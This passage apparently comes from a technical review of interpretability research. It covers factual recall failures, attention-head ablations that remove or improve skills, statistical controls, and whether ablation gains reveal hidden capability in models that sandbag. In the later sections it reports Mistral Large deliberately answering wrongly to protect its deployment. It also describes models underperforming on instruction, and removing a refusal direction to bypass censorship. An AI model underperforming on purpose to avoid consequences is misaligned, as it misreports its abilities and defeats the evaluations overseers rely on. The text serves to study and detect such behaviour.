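The studies by Geva and colleagues and by Hase and colleagues included only facts that the model got right, so their results can't explain why recall fails. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined failures by asking Llama-3.2-3B the same questions in several languages, such as what the main religion in Thailand is. In Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, the model answered only 21.3 percent of the prompts correctly.

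Researchers converted the residual stream at the last position into token scores after each layer. When the model answered Japanese prompts correctly, the English answer's score usually rose first and led at about layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers. Patching experiments suggested that attention brings the English answer to the last position by about layer 17, and that MLP layers 22 to 27 do most of the translation into Japanese.

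In 21.7 percent of the failures, the right English answer appeared in the middle of the network but the model didn't translate it. When asked to translate the same words, the model was right 56.1 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues took the average difference between the model's activations on translation prompts and on factual prompts and added it at layer 21. Among cases with a correct English answer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6 to 67.7 percent.

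In the other 78.3 percent of failures, the right English answer was never the top token. These failures seemed to begin with the relation. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the last position in 43.3 percent of English prompts but only 32.7 percent of the others. Geva and colleagues had found this early step with knockout. To strengthen it, the researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts that included five worked examples and added the result at layer 3. The model then produced more correct English answers, and the heads most important for recall in English became more active.

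Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Each vector is an average over many facts, relations and languages, so it can't contain a specific fact such as the religion of Thailand. The model must have had much of the missing knowledge already. It is less certain that the vectors repaired the model's usual route to the answer, since steering can also make a model use a route it wouldn't take on its own. The greater activity in the English recall heads is some evidence that they did repair the usual route. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than the recall vector. All the results come from one model and ten types of fact.

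Failures of this kind also occur within a single language and in much larger models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode nearly all the facts tested but can't recall many of them directly. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly*, reports that longer reasoning recovers up to 65 percent of these. The evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show which attention heads or MLP layers the extra reasoning engages.

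### Several paths to one fact

In the most recent work on MLPs, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe factual recall as happening through several interpretable paths rather than at a single storage site. Their study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret their separate contributions.

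One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. If ablating the neuron hurt both answers, a researcher who tested only the Gospel question might conclude that it stores a fact about the Bible. The neuron seems more likely to supply the word "John" for both answers and to depend on other components to detect when the word is needed.

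"Many neurons" can still be a small share of those in a large model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, reports that ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss in predicting text by only 2.9 percent. The model therefore relies mostly on a minority of its neurons for any one text, though it may rely on a different minority for the next.

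Neither study measures how much the value-output paths of attention heads add to recall. But several MLP contributions to one fact fit well with the additive picture from Pythia-2.8b and help explain why an edit at one layer can succeed while the original fact remains in others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found a similar problem in models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

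## When removing heads destroys or improves a skill

Researchers have destroyed most of one model's arithmetic ability by zeroing five attention heads, and improved another's by zeroing at most three. These results might seem surprising because arithmetic takes several steps, which could make it less likely than a single fact to depend on a few parts of a model.

### Finding the heads that a skill needs

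In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of heads that a model needs for one skill and little else. The obvious method is to zero each head in turn, leave off the one whose removal damages the skill most, and repeat. Finding five heads this way in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024, takes 5,120 evaluations.

They needed only 100, because they switched off about 20 heads at a time. Each run used a different selection, arranged so that every head was off about equally often, in this case about twice. After each run they recorded the model's accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If accuracy collapses in two runs and only one head was off in both, that head is the likely cause. To apply this reasoning to all the heads at once, they fitted the equation

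yᵢ ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here yᵢ is the accuracy in run *i*, β₀ is the baseline accuracy, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head *j* was off in that run and 0 otherwise. The unknown xⱼ is the change in accuracy from removing head *j*. A hundred measurements can't determine 1,024 unknowns, so they used Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the xⱼ and therefore sets most of them to zero. The method assumes that only a few heads matter much and that their effects roughly add up. The second assumption ignores compensation between heads.

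They then zeroed the five heads with the most negative estimates and tested the model on the full datasets. The table shows some of the results as changes in percentage points. The last column averages four general benchmarks.

| Model | Skill | Intact accuracy | Change on the skill | General change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Word problems | 78.5% | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Word problems | 82.6% | −60.5 | −1.0 |
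| Llama-3.1-8B | Writing code | 58.4% | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Writing code | 53.6% | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rhyming | 65.5% | −18.3 | −2.7 |

The heads matter for more than the dataset used to find them. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads found with word problems also lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of short sums, by 60.2 points. Removing heads found with Arithmetic lowered accuracy on word problems by 37.2 points. These drops were not mainly due to using zeros as the replacement values, since replacing the heads' outputs with their means still lowered accuracy on word problems by 36.3 points.

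The small average loss on the general benchmarks may understate the damage, because in all four the model chooses among given answers, which could miss damage to longer answers. Bair and colleagues also excluded what they call universal heads, which several skills depend on. Zeroing one of these in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning. Some heads therefore matter mainly for one skill, but a model can also lose that skill when a head used for many skills is removed.

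### Fetching the numbers or doing the sum

Two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, accounted for 35 points of the loss on word problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already identified the same two heads in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied simple arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B. Patching in that study showed that only a few heads matter, and that each copies information from one number or from the operator to the last position. The layer 16 head tends to attend to the first number, and the layer 15 head to the second.

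MLP layers appear to do the calculation. A linear probe could recover the answer accurately only at the last position and from layer 16 onward. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough to keep most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and their combined effect makes it the model's answer.

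Zeroing the two heads leaves these neurons without the numbers they need. Arithmetic therefore depends on the heads, but the rules for combining the numbers are mostly elsewhere. Bair and colleagues call such heads necessary but not sufficient. When they kept the heads for a task but switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. Word problems involve more than a single sum, so the same heads may have other roles there.

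Some heads help a model answer questions in a particular format. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing one head in the first layer lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 64.5 to 23.4 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with the same multiple-choice structure, from 60.4 to 23.7 percent, but accuracy on word problems fell by only 1.3 points. The head apparently helps the model answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, so the biology result alone does not show that it holds dangerous knowledge. Bair and colleagues found similar heads in the one-billion-parameter Llama but not in the eight-billion-parameter one.

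### What the same head does in ordinary text

A researcher can catch such a mistake only by testing the right additional task, and it's hard to know in advance which task that is. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for examining what a head attends to across a wide range of text. The paper concludes from its own cases and earlier work that a head's behaviour across such text rarely matches the role a narrow task suggests.

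One of their cases is an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Previous research found that it helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the head also does two unrelated things. When the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same for long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours differ inside the head as well as in the text.

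Even these examples don't fully show what the head does with years. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. If the head matters for reading dates, removing it might still show no harm on a test that used only dates from the 1990s. They observed this head without ablating it, so it is unclear how much the model relies on any of the three behaviours.

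### When accuracy goes up

Removing a head can also make a model better at a task, as Michel and colleagues found for four heads in their translation model. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three language models of about three billion parameters. For each model and task they:

1. Zeroed every head separately and measured accuracy on a discovery set, usually of 2,000 questions.
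2. Kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best results.
3. Zeroed every pair and every group of three from these ten, 165 combinations in all, on the same questions.
4. Chose the best set of one, two or three heads and measured its effect on a separate test set.

The table shows the test-set gains in percentage points. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, HellaSwag of questions about the most plausible continuation of a text, and MBPP of short programming problems.

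| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +13.1 | +2.4 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.4 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +6.3 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +5.2 |

The largest gain was on Arithmetic, where SmolLM3, tested without its reasoning mode, improved from 70.4 to 83.5 percent and made 44 percent fewer errors. Nine of the twelve gains were between one and three points, and Nguyen and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The 1.6-point gain on MBPP amounts to 8 more correct answers out of 500, which could be luck. The 1.3-point gain on HellaSwag is harder to attribute to luck, because it amounts to about 130 more correct answers out of 10,042.

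Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B. Zeroing the five heads that Bair and colleagues had identified using word problems lowered the model's accuracy on Arithmetic from 68 to 15 percent, while zeroing the set that Nguyen and colleagues chose raised it from 68 to 74 percent.

Other researchers report similar gains. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a small number of heads with extreme importance scores improved code completion, but accuracy collapsed after a few hundred were zeroed. Removing random heads caused a gradual decline. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single head from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, improved retrieval by up to 1.2 percent.

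### How training can produce a harmful head

It may seem odd that training would leave a model with heads that make it worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen in a small attention model with three heads, even when training finds the best possible solution. The model learns two tasks whose inputs come from U, V and W, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance:

- Task A shows (U, V, 0), and the right answer is bV.
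- Task B shows (U, 0, W), and the right answer is aU + cW.

The numbers a, b and c are positive constants. U appears in both tasks, but it is useful only in task B, and in task A the model should ignore it. For an input (x₀, x₁, x₂), the model's prediction works out to

prediction = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model has to use the same w₀ in both tasks. Its average squared errors are

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

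error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

If both tasks count equally, the total error is lowest when w₁ = b, w₂ = c and w₀ = a/2, which is halfway between the best value for task A (0) and the best value for task B (a). For example, if a = 2 and b = c = 1, the fully trained model predicts U + V on task A, where the right answer is V.

| Model | w₀ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for task A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
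| Best for task B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Trained on both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on both, U's head removed | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last row assumes that one head contributes all of w₀ and nothing else. The training objective doesn't require this, because any split of w₀ among the three heads gives the same error as long as their contributions add up to a/2.

The central proof shows that gradient descent from very small random weights nevertheless puts almost all of w₀ in one head. At first, a head's contribution is approximately the product of its four weights (query, key, value and output). Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. A head that gets slightly ahead therefore grows faster and faster, and corrects most of the error before the other two heads are large enough to matter.

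The same happens for V and W, and each of the three heads is equally likely to end up handling each input. The chance that U's head handles neither V nor W is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In that case, removing the head eliminates the error on task A and quadruples the error on task B, as in the table. If U and W share a head, removing it still reduces the error on task A but increases the error on task B even more. If U and V share a head, removing it also deletes the signal that task A needs.

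The improvement on task A in this example comes entirely from removing interference, and performance on task B gets worse. The intact model gave U the same weight on every input because that was the best compromise between the two tasks. No part of it detected task A and suppressed a better answer.

Unlike this model, a real language model can usually identify the task from the prompt, so it could learn to ignore U when U is useless. The proof also assumes noiseless data and features that don't interact. Nguyen and colleagues say the proof doesn't establish why their language models improved, but they cite earlier work on multilingual models in which removing heads that caused interference between languages improved performance in a target language.

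If their explanation is right, removing a head that interferes with one task should harm another. But they compare each ablated model with the intact one only on the task used to choose the heads, so their results don't show whether SmolLM3 got worse at anything when it got better at arithmetic. Other explanations therefore remain possible. For instance, the zeros themselves may push the model toward the right answer, as in the 5 + s example.

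### Testing on new questions and against other heads

A search through hundreds of heads will find some that seem to help or hurt. Suppose removing a head of SmolLM3 never had any real effect, and the measured changes in accuracy were noise with a standard deviation of one point. Removing the best of its 576 heads would still appear to improve accuracy by about three points. That is larger than most of the gains in the table, so the separate test sets are essential. Those test sets don't show whether a search on different questions would choose the same heads, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine this sufficiently.

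For comparison, Bair and colleagues zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B that the search had not chosen. This lowered accuracy on word problems by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Removing arbitrary heads can therefore do some damage, but far less than the 40.6 points lost by removing the selected heads.

Huang made this comparison more carefully for the copying task in GPT-2 small. Removing one of the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats on 100 new prompts. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, and heads in some layers may generally matter more than others. Huang therefore also drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, excluding the selected heads.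 Their average was 0.051. None of the 2,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the selected five. Huang removed the heads one at a time, so these results do not show what removing five together would do.

If k of B control sets do at least as well as the selected set, the estimated p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 1,000 random sets of heads matches the selected set's effect, p is about 0.001. With only five random sets, p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used five random draws. That was enough to show that random heads give inconsistent gains and sometimes losses in models told to underperform, but too few to show by this test alone that a selected set is exceptional.

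Removing selected heads can harm a task more than removing random heads does, even if the effect isn't specific to that task. Huang also measured how removing the selected heads affected simple addition. It hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than addition, but 7.8 percent of comparisons with random sets would produce a difference at least that large. In a repetition with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to it. The smaller DistilGPT2 did show a specific effect, with p = 0.001.

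### Comparing with an untrained network

Another control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested.

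The paper demonstrates the problem using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing. But probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from those copies. Much of the information the probes used was apparently already in the words of the review. When probes predicted parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model were distinguishable from the random copies.

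This control needs adapting for ablations. An untrained network can't solve word problems, so removing its heads can't lower its accuracy on them. The control is more useful for testing gains. Suppose an untrained network answers "no" to every BoolQ question, and most of the right answers are "yes". Zeroing a head might make it answer "yes" every time. Its accuracy would rise, even on new questions, although it still couldn't read the passage. If a search found gains of two points in untrained networks, similar gains in trained ones would be weak evidence of an improved skill. For losses, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more suitable comparisons, including partly trained models and models in which only one block has random weights.

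More than one set of heads can pass all these tests. The paper gives the example of an OR gate fed by two units that each copy the input. A circuit with either unit alone works perfectly, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't decide between the two, because they are the same size.

Different searches often return different heads. With 100 runs, Bair and colleagues' method found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when they removed heads one at a time. With 300 runs, it found about half. But the two heads that attend to the numbers in a sum appear in all seven sets they list for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence for those two is much stronger than for most of the others.

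## From an ablation result to a claim of hidden capability

When researchers told Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to underperform, it answered 17.75 percent of a set of grade-school science questions correctly. When they also zeroed some of its attention heads, it answered 81.5 percent. It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answers all along and was holding them back. Here the researchers knew why the first score was low, because they had given the instruction. Someone who saw only the two scores would have to argue like this:

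1. The model scores higher after the ablation.
2. The ablation added no information about the answers.
3. So the intact model already held that information.
4. So the intact model could have used it, and may have been withholding it.

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its ability in an evaluation. Companies and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they have good reason to want to be able to infer hidden capability from an ablation result. But each step of that inference needs its own evidence, and a large gain in score after ablation does not provide all of it.

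### Is the higher score more than guessing?

The result for Qwen comes from *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, in which Niyigaba and colleagues studied four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 400 questions from the MMLU exam twice, once asking for correct answers and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt and linked two heads if their outputs varied together from question to question, keeping the strongest 25 percent of links. They then sorted the heads into groups with many links among them, using separate honest runs, and gave each head a score:

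Δᵢ = (links to its own group when underperforming − links when honest) / (M − 1)

On average, heads lost links to their own group when the model underperformed. This held in all four models and with four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest prompt had a much smaller effect. Niyigaba and colleagues zeroed the heads that had lost the most links, and only at the last token.

For comparison, the researchers drew 20 random sets of heads of each of three kinds: any heads, the same number of heads from each layer, and heads with similar numbers of links. Ablating the selected heads raised MMLU accuracy more than the average for each kind of random set, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. When the model was answering honestly, the same ablation lowered its accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The gain therefore depends on which heads the researchers remove, and the ablation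 does not cause general damage.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two models instructed to underperform, with no other method added. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and ARC consists of the grade-school science questions. The figures for the intact models follow from the gains that Niyigaba and colleagues report.

| Model | Test | Intact | Random heads zeroed | Selected heads zeroed |
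|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | MMLU | 24.25 | 22.40 | 53.00 |
| Mistral-24B | WMDP | 24.75 | 22.15 | 45.50 |
| Mistral-24B | ARC | 16.50 | 14.05 | 60.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | MMLU | 27.25 | 27.05 | 64.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | WMDP | 30.25 | 28.10 | 61.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | ARC | 17.75 | 16.90 | 81.50 |

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. On 13,228 MMLU questions, three versions of the selection method raised Mistral's accuracy by 12 to 18 points, well below the 28.75 points in the table. Selecting heads at random from the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.83 points.

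These questions have four options, so a model that picks letters at random should get about 25 percent right. Every score in the last column is far above that. Llama-3.3-70B did much worse on ARC. It scored 6.5 percent under the instruction, 10.75 percent with a prefilled answer (a short phrase that commits the model to giving the correct option), and 21.5 percent with both the prefilled answer and the ablation. The last score is more than three times the first, but an intervention that only stopped the model from following the instruction, and left it choosing letters at random, would have done slightly better.

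This figure may understate the ablation's effect on Llama, because combining methods can lower a model's score. Mistral scored 53 percent on MMLU with the ablation alone but only 36.75 percent with the ablation and a prefilled answer. When Niyigaba and colleagues combined the ablation with five worked examples instead, Llama scored 46.92 percent on ARC, which is too high to be the result of guessing.

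### What a score below chance shows

Llama's starting score of 6.5 percent may be better evidence of knowledge than the rise to 21.5, because it is below chance. Clinical psychologists use below-chance scores to detect people who feign memory loss. On a test with two options, someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right, so someone who gets far fewer right must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

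With four options the inference is weaker, because a model can score zero by recognising one wrong option in each question and choosing it, without knowing which of the other three is right. Suppose Llama recognised the right answer to a share k of the questions and always avoided it, and guessed on the rest. Its score of 6.5 percent would then mean that (1 − k)/4 = 0.065, so k = 0.74, and its best possible score would be 0.74 + 0.065, or about 80 percent. Suppose instead that it could recognise only one wrong option on that 74 percent of questions. It would still score 6.5 percent when it tried to fail, but only about 31 percent when it tried to succeed. A score far below chance therefore shows that the model knows something about the options, but not how much it knows.

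A model can also underperform without falling below chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three models of four to eight billion parameters to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10 percent. Across four subjects, the lowest score by any model on any subject was 15.6 percent. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring the letters E and F, regardless of what the options were. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

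Qwen-2.5-7B could avoid right answers but did not do so when told to "underperform." When Cacioli asked it for the least likely option, its accuracy fell as low as 2.4 percent, so an inability to spot wrong answers doesn't explain every failure to underperform.

### Could the ablation have supplied the answers?

An ablation seems unable to teach a model anything, since it only removes something. But someone chose what to remove, and that choice can carry information. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used questions with known answers to choose up to three of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. The number of possible choices is

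672 + 225,456 + 50,351,840 = 50,577,968

and the base-2 logarithm of this number is about 25.6. Their choice could therefore carry at most 26 bits of information. The answers to 1,000 four-option questions take 2,000 bits, two for each question, so the list of removed heads can't contain them.

Selecting one of 50 million ablations, a choice of about 26 bits, can still produce some false gains. If each ablation turned the model into an independent random guesser, the best one would score about 33 percent on the 1,000 questions, eight points above chance. On new questions it would fall back to 25 percent. Such selection can't explain a score like 81.5 percent, even on the questions used for the search.

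Choosing a larger set of heads can in principle add more information. Specifying 50 heads out of 1,000, for example, takes about 280 bits. But this information matters only to the extent that the choice depends on the right answers. Niyigaba and colleagues ranked heads by comparing activations, without checking whether answers were correct, and used an answer key only to tune settings.

Changing a model's preference for certain answers takes far less information. Let pₗ be the share of questions on which a model picks letter *l*, and qₗ the share on which *l* is right. If the model ignores the content of the questions, its expected accuracy is

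Σₗ pₗqₗ

A model that always picks the same letter scores at chance if every letter is correct equally often, whichever letter it prefers. If the answer key is uneven, its score depends on that preference. Even an untrained network could therefore gain on a yes-or-no test by switching from always answering "no" to always answering "yes", if "yes" is correct more often. Choosing between these two habits takes only one bit of information, and the gain disappears only on a balanced test.

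Letter preferences in real models can be strong enough for this to matter. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a test in which Llama-3-8B was again told to underperform, on 2,000 questions with the options in two different orders. The model chose E on 51.2 percent of the questions in the original order and on 49.9 percent after every option had moved to a new letter. In the new order, it was right on 72.1 percent of the questions where the answer was E and 4.3 percent of those where it was A. The content of the options still had some influence, since the model chose E much more often when E was right than it did overall. Anyone who ablates a model like this should therefore rotate the options and check that any gain in accuracy holds for every letter.

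The information count comes out differently when researchers train the intervention on correct answers. Besides zeroing heads, Niyigaba and colleagues tried replacing a head's output z with

z′ = gz + u(vᵀz)

They learned the number g and the vectors u and v from four correctly answered MMLU questions. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on ARC, again in percent.

| Heads | Outputs zeroed | Outputs replaced after training |
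|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.05 | 64.13 |
| Selected | 60.50 | 89.85 |

Zeroing random heads did nothing useful, but training an intervention on random heads raised the score about as high as zeroing the selected ones. So a gain from a trained intervention is poor evidence that the chosen heads had been suppressing anything, though it could still be good evidence of what the rest of the model knows. Four multiple-choice answers contain only eight bits of information, and MMLU questions are not ARC questions, so the training can't have taught Mistral the science it needed. It more likely taught the model to ignore the instruction. With thousands of examples, training could teach the skill itself, and a higher score would then not be evidence of the model's earlier abilities.

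### In what sense did the intact model hold the answers?

If the gain isn't due to luck, a letter preference or training, the information must come from the weights that the ablation left in place, which the intact model also has. That isn't enough to show that the intact model "knew" the answer, because a network's weights can support many computations that the network never carries out.

Gekhman and colleagues give the most exact definition of hidden knowledge available. It builds on their measure of knowledge, the share of answer pairs ranked correctly, here called K. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score satisfies

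average K (internal) > highest average K (any external score) + Δ

An internal score can use any of the model's intermediate computations, with or without a probe. The margin Δ excludes differences too small to be statistically significant. The average gap of 40 percent is their probe's lead over the best of three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

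One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer first. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe likewise ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

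An ablated model's output probabilities could also serve as an internal score, since they come from an altered run of the same network. If they rank answers better than every external score of the intact model, the model has hidden knowledge under the definition. But the definition doesn't restrict how the internal score is computed, and an intervention can produce the right answer by a path that the intact model does not use, as the toy network with a dormant unit showed. "Hidden knowledge" in this sense means that someone can extract the answer from the model's computations, whether or not the intact model uses that information.

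The Volvo question also shows why the information may be useless to the model itself. The probe only has to recognise a correct answer supplied by someone else. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among each model's own 1,000 attempts, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When they added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32 percent. The models could not have achieved most of that improvement on their own, because it depended on answers they had not produced in any of their 1,000 attempts. The evidence covers only four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book.

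### Facts behind political censorship

Political censorship offers a more natural test, because the reason a model doesn't answer is usually obvious. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked open-weight models about events that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In four models with about four to nine billion parameters, Frank removed a single residual-stream direction that separates these questions from ordinary ones. Three then gave mostly or partly accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, gave false accounts that replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and the Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo.

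The three successes were modest. Human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 of 32 after it, while the number of evasive answers fell from six to four. These models already answered accurately fairly often, so the intervention had little left to reveal. Small samples can also be misleading. In a separate screen of 46 models, Frank first used eight prompts of each kind and found that Kimi-K2 censored Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones. With 32 prompts of each kind, the gap was 9 points.

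After the direction was removed from Qwen3-8B, raters found that 39 percent of its 96 answers described the wrong event, another 20 percent gave the wrong date, and only 1 percent were accurate. These errors are not evidence that the model doesn't know about the events, because the intervention itself may have caused them. Frank suggests that in this model the direction also carries facts about the events, so removing it takes out the answer along with the censorship. Some of the answers also came from strong versions of the intervention, which can make the text incoherent.

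The best evidence in the study comes from running the model without any intervention. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese, on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Since nothing inside the model was altered, the English answers can't be the product of an unnatural internal state. The earlier work on multilingual recall showed that a model can know a fact in English and fail to retrieve it in another language. But such a failure normally leads to a wrong answer rather than a refusal, so refusals on exactly these topics look like learned behavior.

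### Failing to use information, or withholding it

Even if the intact model held the answers in a usable form, its low score could have several causes. The table lists four and, for each, a method other than ablation that should raise the score.

| Cause | Why the intact model scores low | What else should raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Heads that help with other tasks disturb this one | Further training on this task |
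| Ordinary failure | The model doesn't retrieve or express what it has | Other wordings, worked examples, longer reasoning |
| Trained suppression | Training taught it to avoid certain answers | Asking in a setting where it did not learn to avoid them |
| Strategy | It expects a high score to have consequences it should avoid | Changing the consequences |

Only the last of these is sandbagging in the full sense. Interference is a serious alternative explanation, because removing a few heads also improved models that nobody had told to underperform, in one case by 13 points on arithmetic. The Volvo question is a case of ordinary failure, and the censorship of GLM-Z1 is probably trained suppression. The causes can also occur together. A model that learned to give poor answers on some topic might do so without anything like a plan.

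In the experiments of Niyigaba and colleagues, the models underperformed because they were following an instruction. Without it, the same models could answer the questions, so these honest runs established the capability before anyone zeroed a head. The ablation adds evidence about which heads matter for following the instruction. Finding those heads also requires an honest run, or something close to it, and an auditor who already has one hardly needs the ablation to show that the capability exists.

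Evidence of strategy has to come from varying the incentives. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues describe one of the clearest cases. They encouraged Mistral Large to do its best on 30 mathematics word problems, but let it find a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved only 20. In its written reasoning, it said that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give a wrong one. In the control version, the note said that it would not be deployed if it did badly. Together, the reversed note and the written reasoning support a claim about strategy that accuracy alone could not.

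### Noise injection and its later record

Tice and colleagues wanted a way to detect underperformance without such clues. They reasoned that random changes to a model's weights would sometimes disrupt the underperformance while leaving much of the underlying skill intact. They added random noise of about a hundred different strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and computed

φ = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

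φ was between 1.00 and 1.14 in models answering honestly, and between 1.18 and 10.29 in models instructed to underperform. A simple classifier using only φ distinguished the two conditions with 96 percent accuracy, including in models that were not in its training data.

Like any gain that starts below chance, the ratio φ can rise without any skill reappearing. If a model scores 10 percent on four-option questions and noise makes it guess at random, φ is 2.5. Random guessing can't be the whole explanation, because φ was also about 1.8 for two small models on word problems that require a number, where guessing hardly ever works. Two noisy versions of Mistral Large each solved all 30 of their problems. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation even across some 500 noisy runs.

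Later results have been mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added noise to two models that their colleagues had trained to underperform on certain tests. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied so much between tasks that no threshold would separate the two groups. Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise raised Llama-3.3-70B's ARC score to an average of 30 percent across five trials, with a standard deviation of 30 points. A method whose results depend this much on the random numbers can still reveal a hidden skill, but it can't show that a skill is absent.

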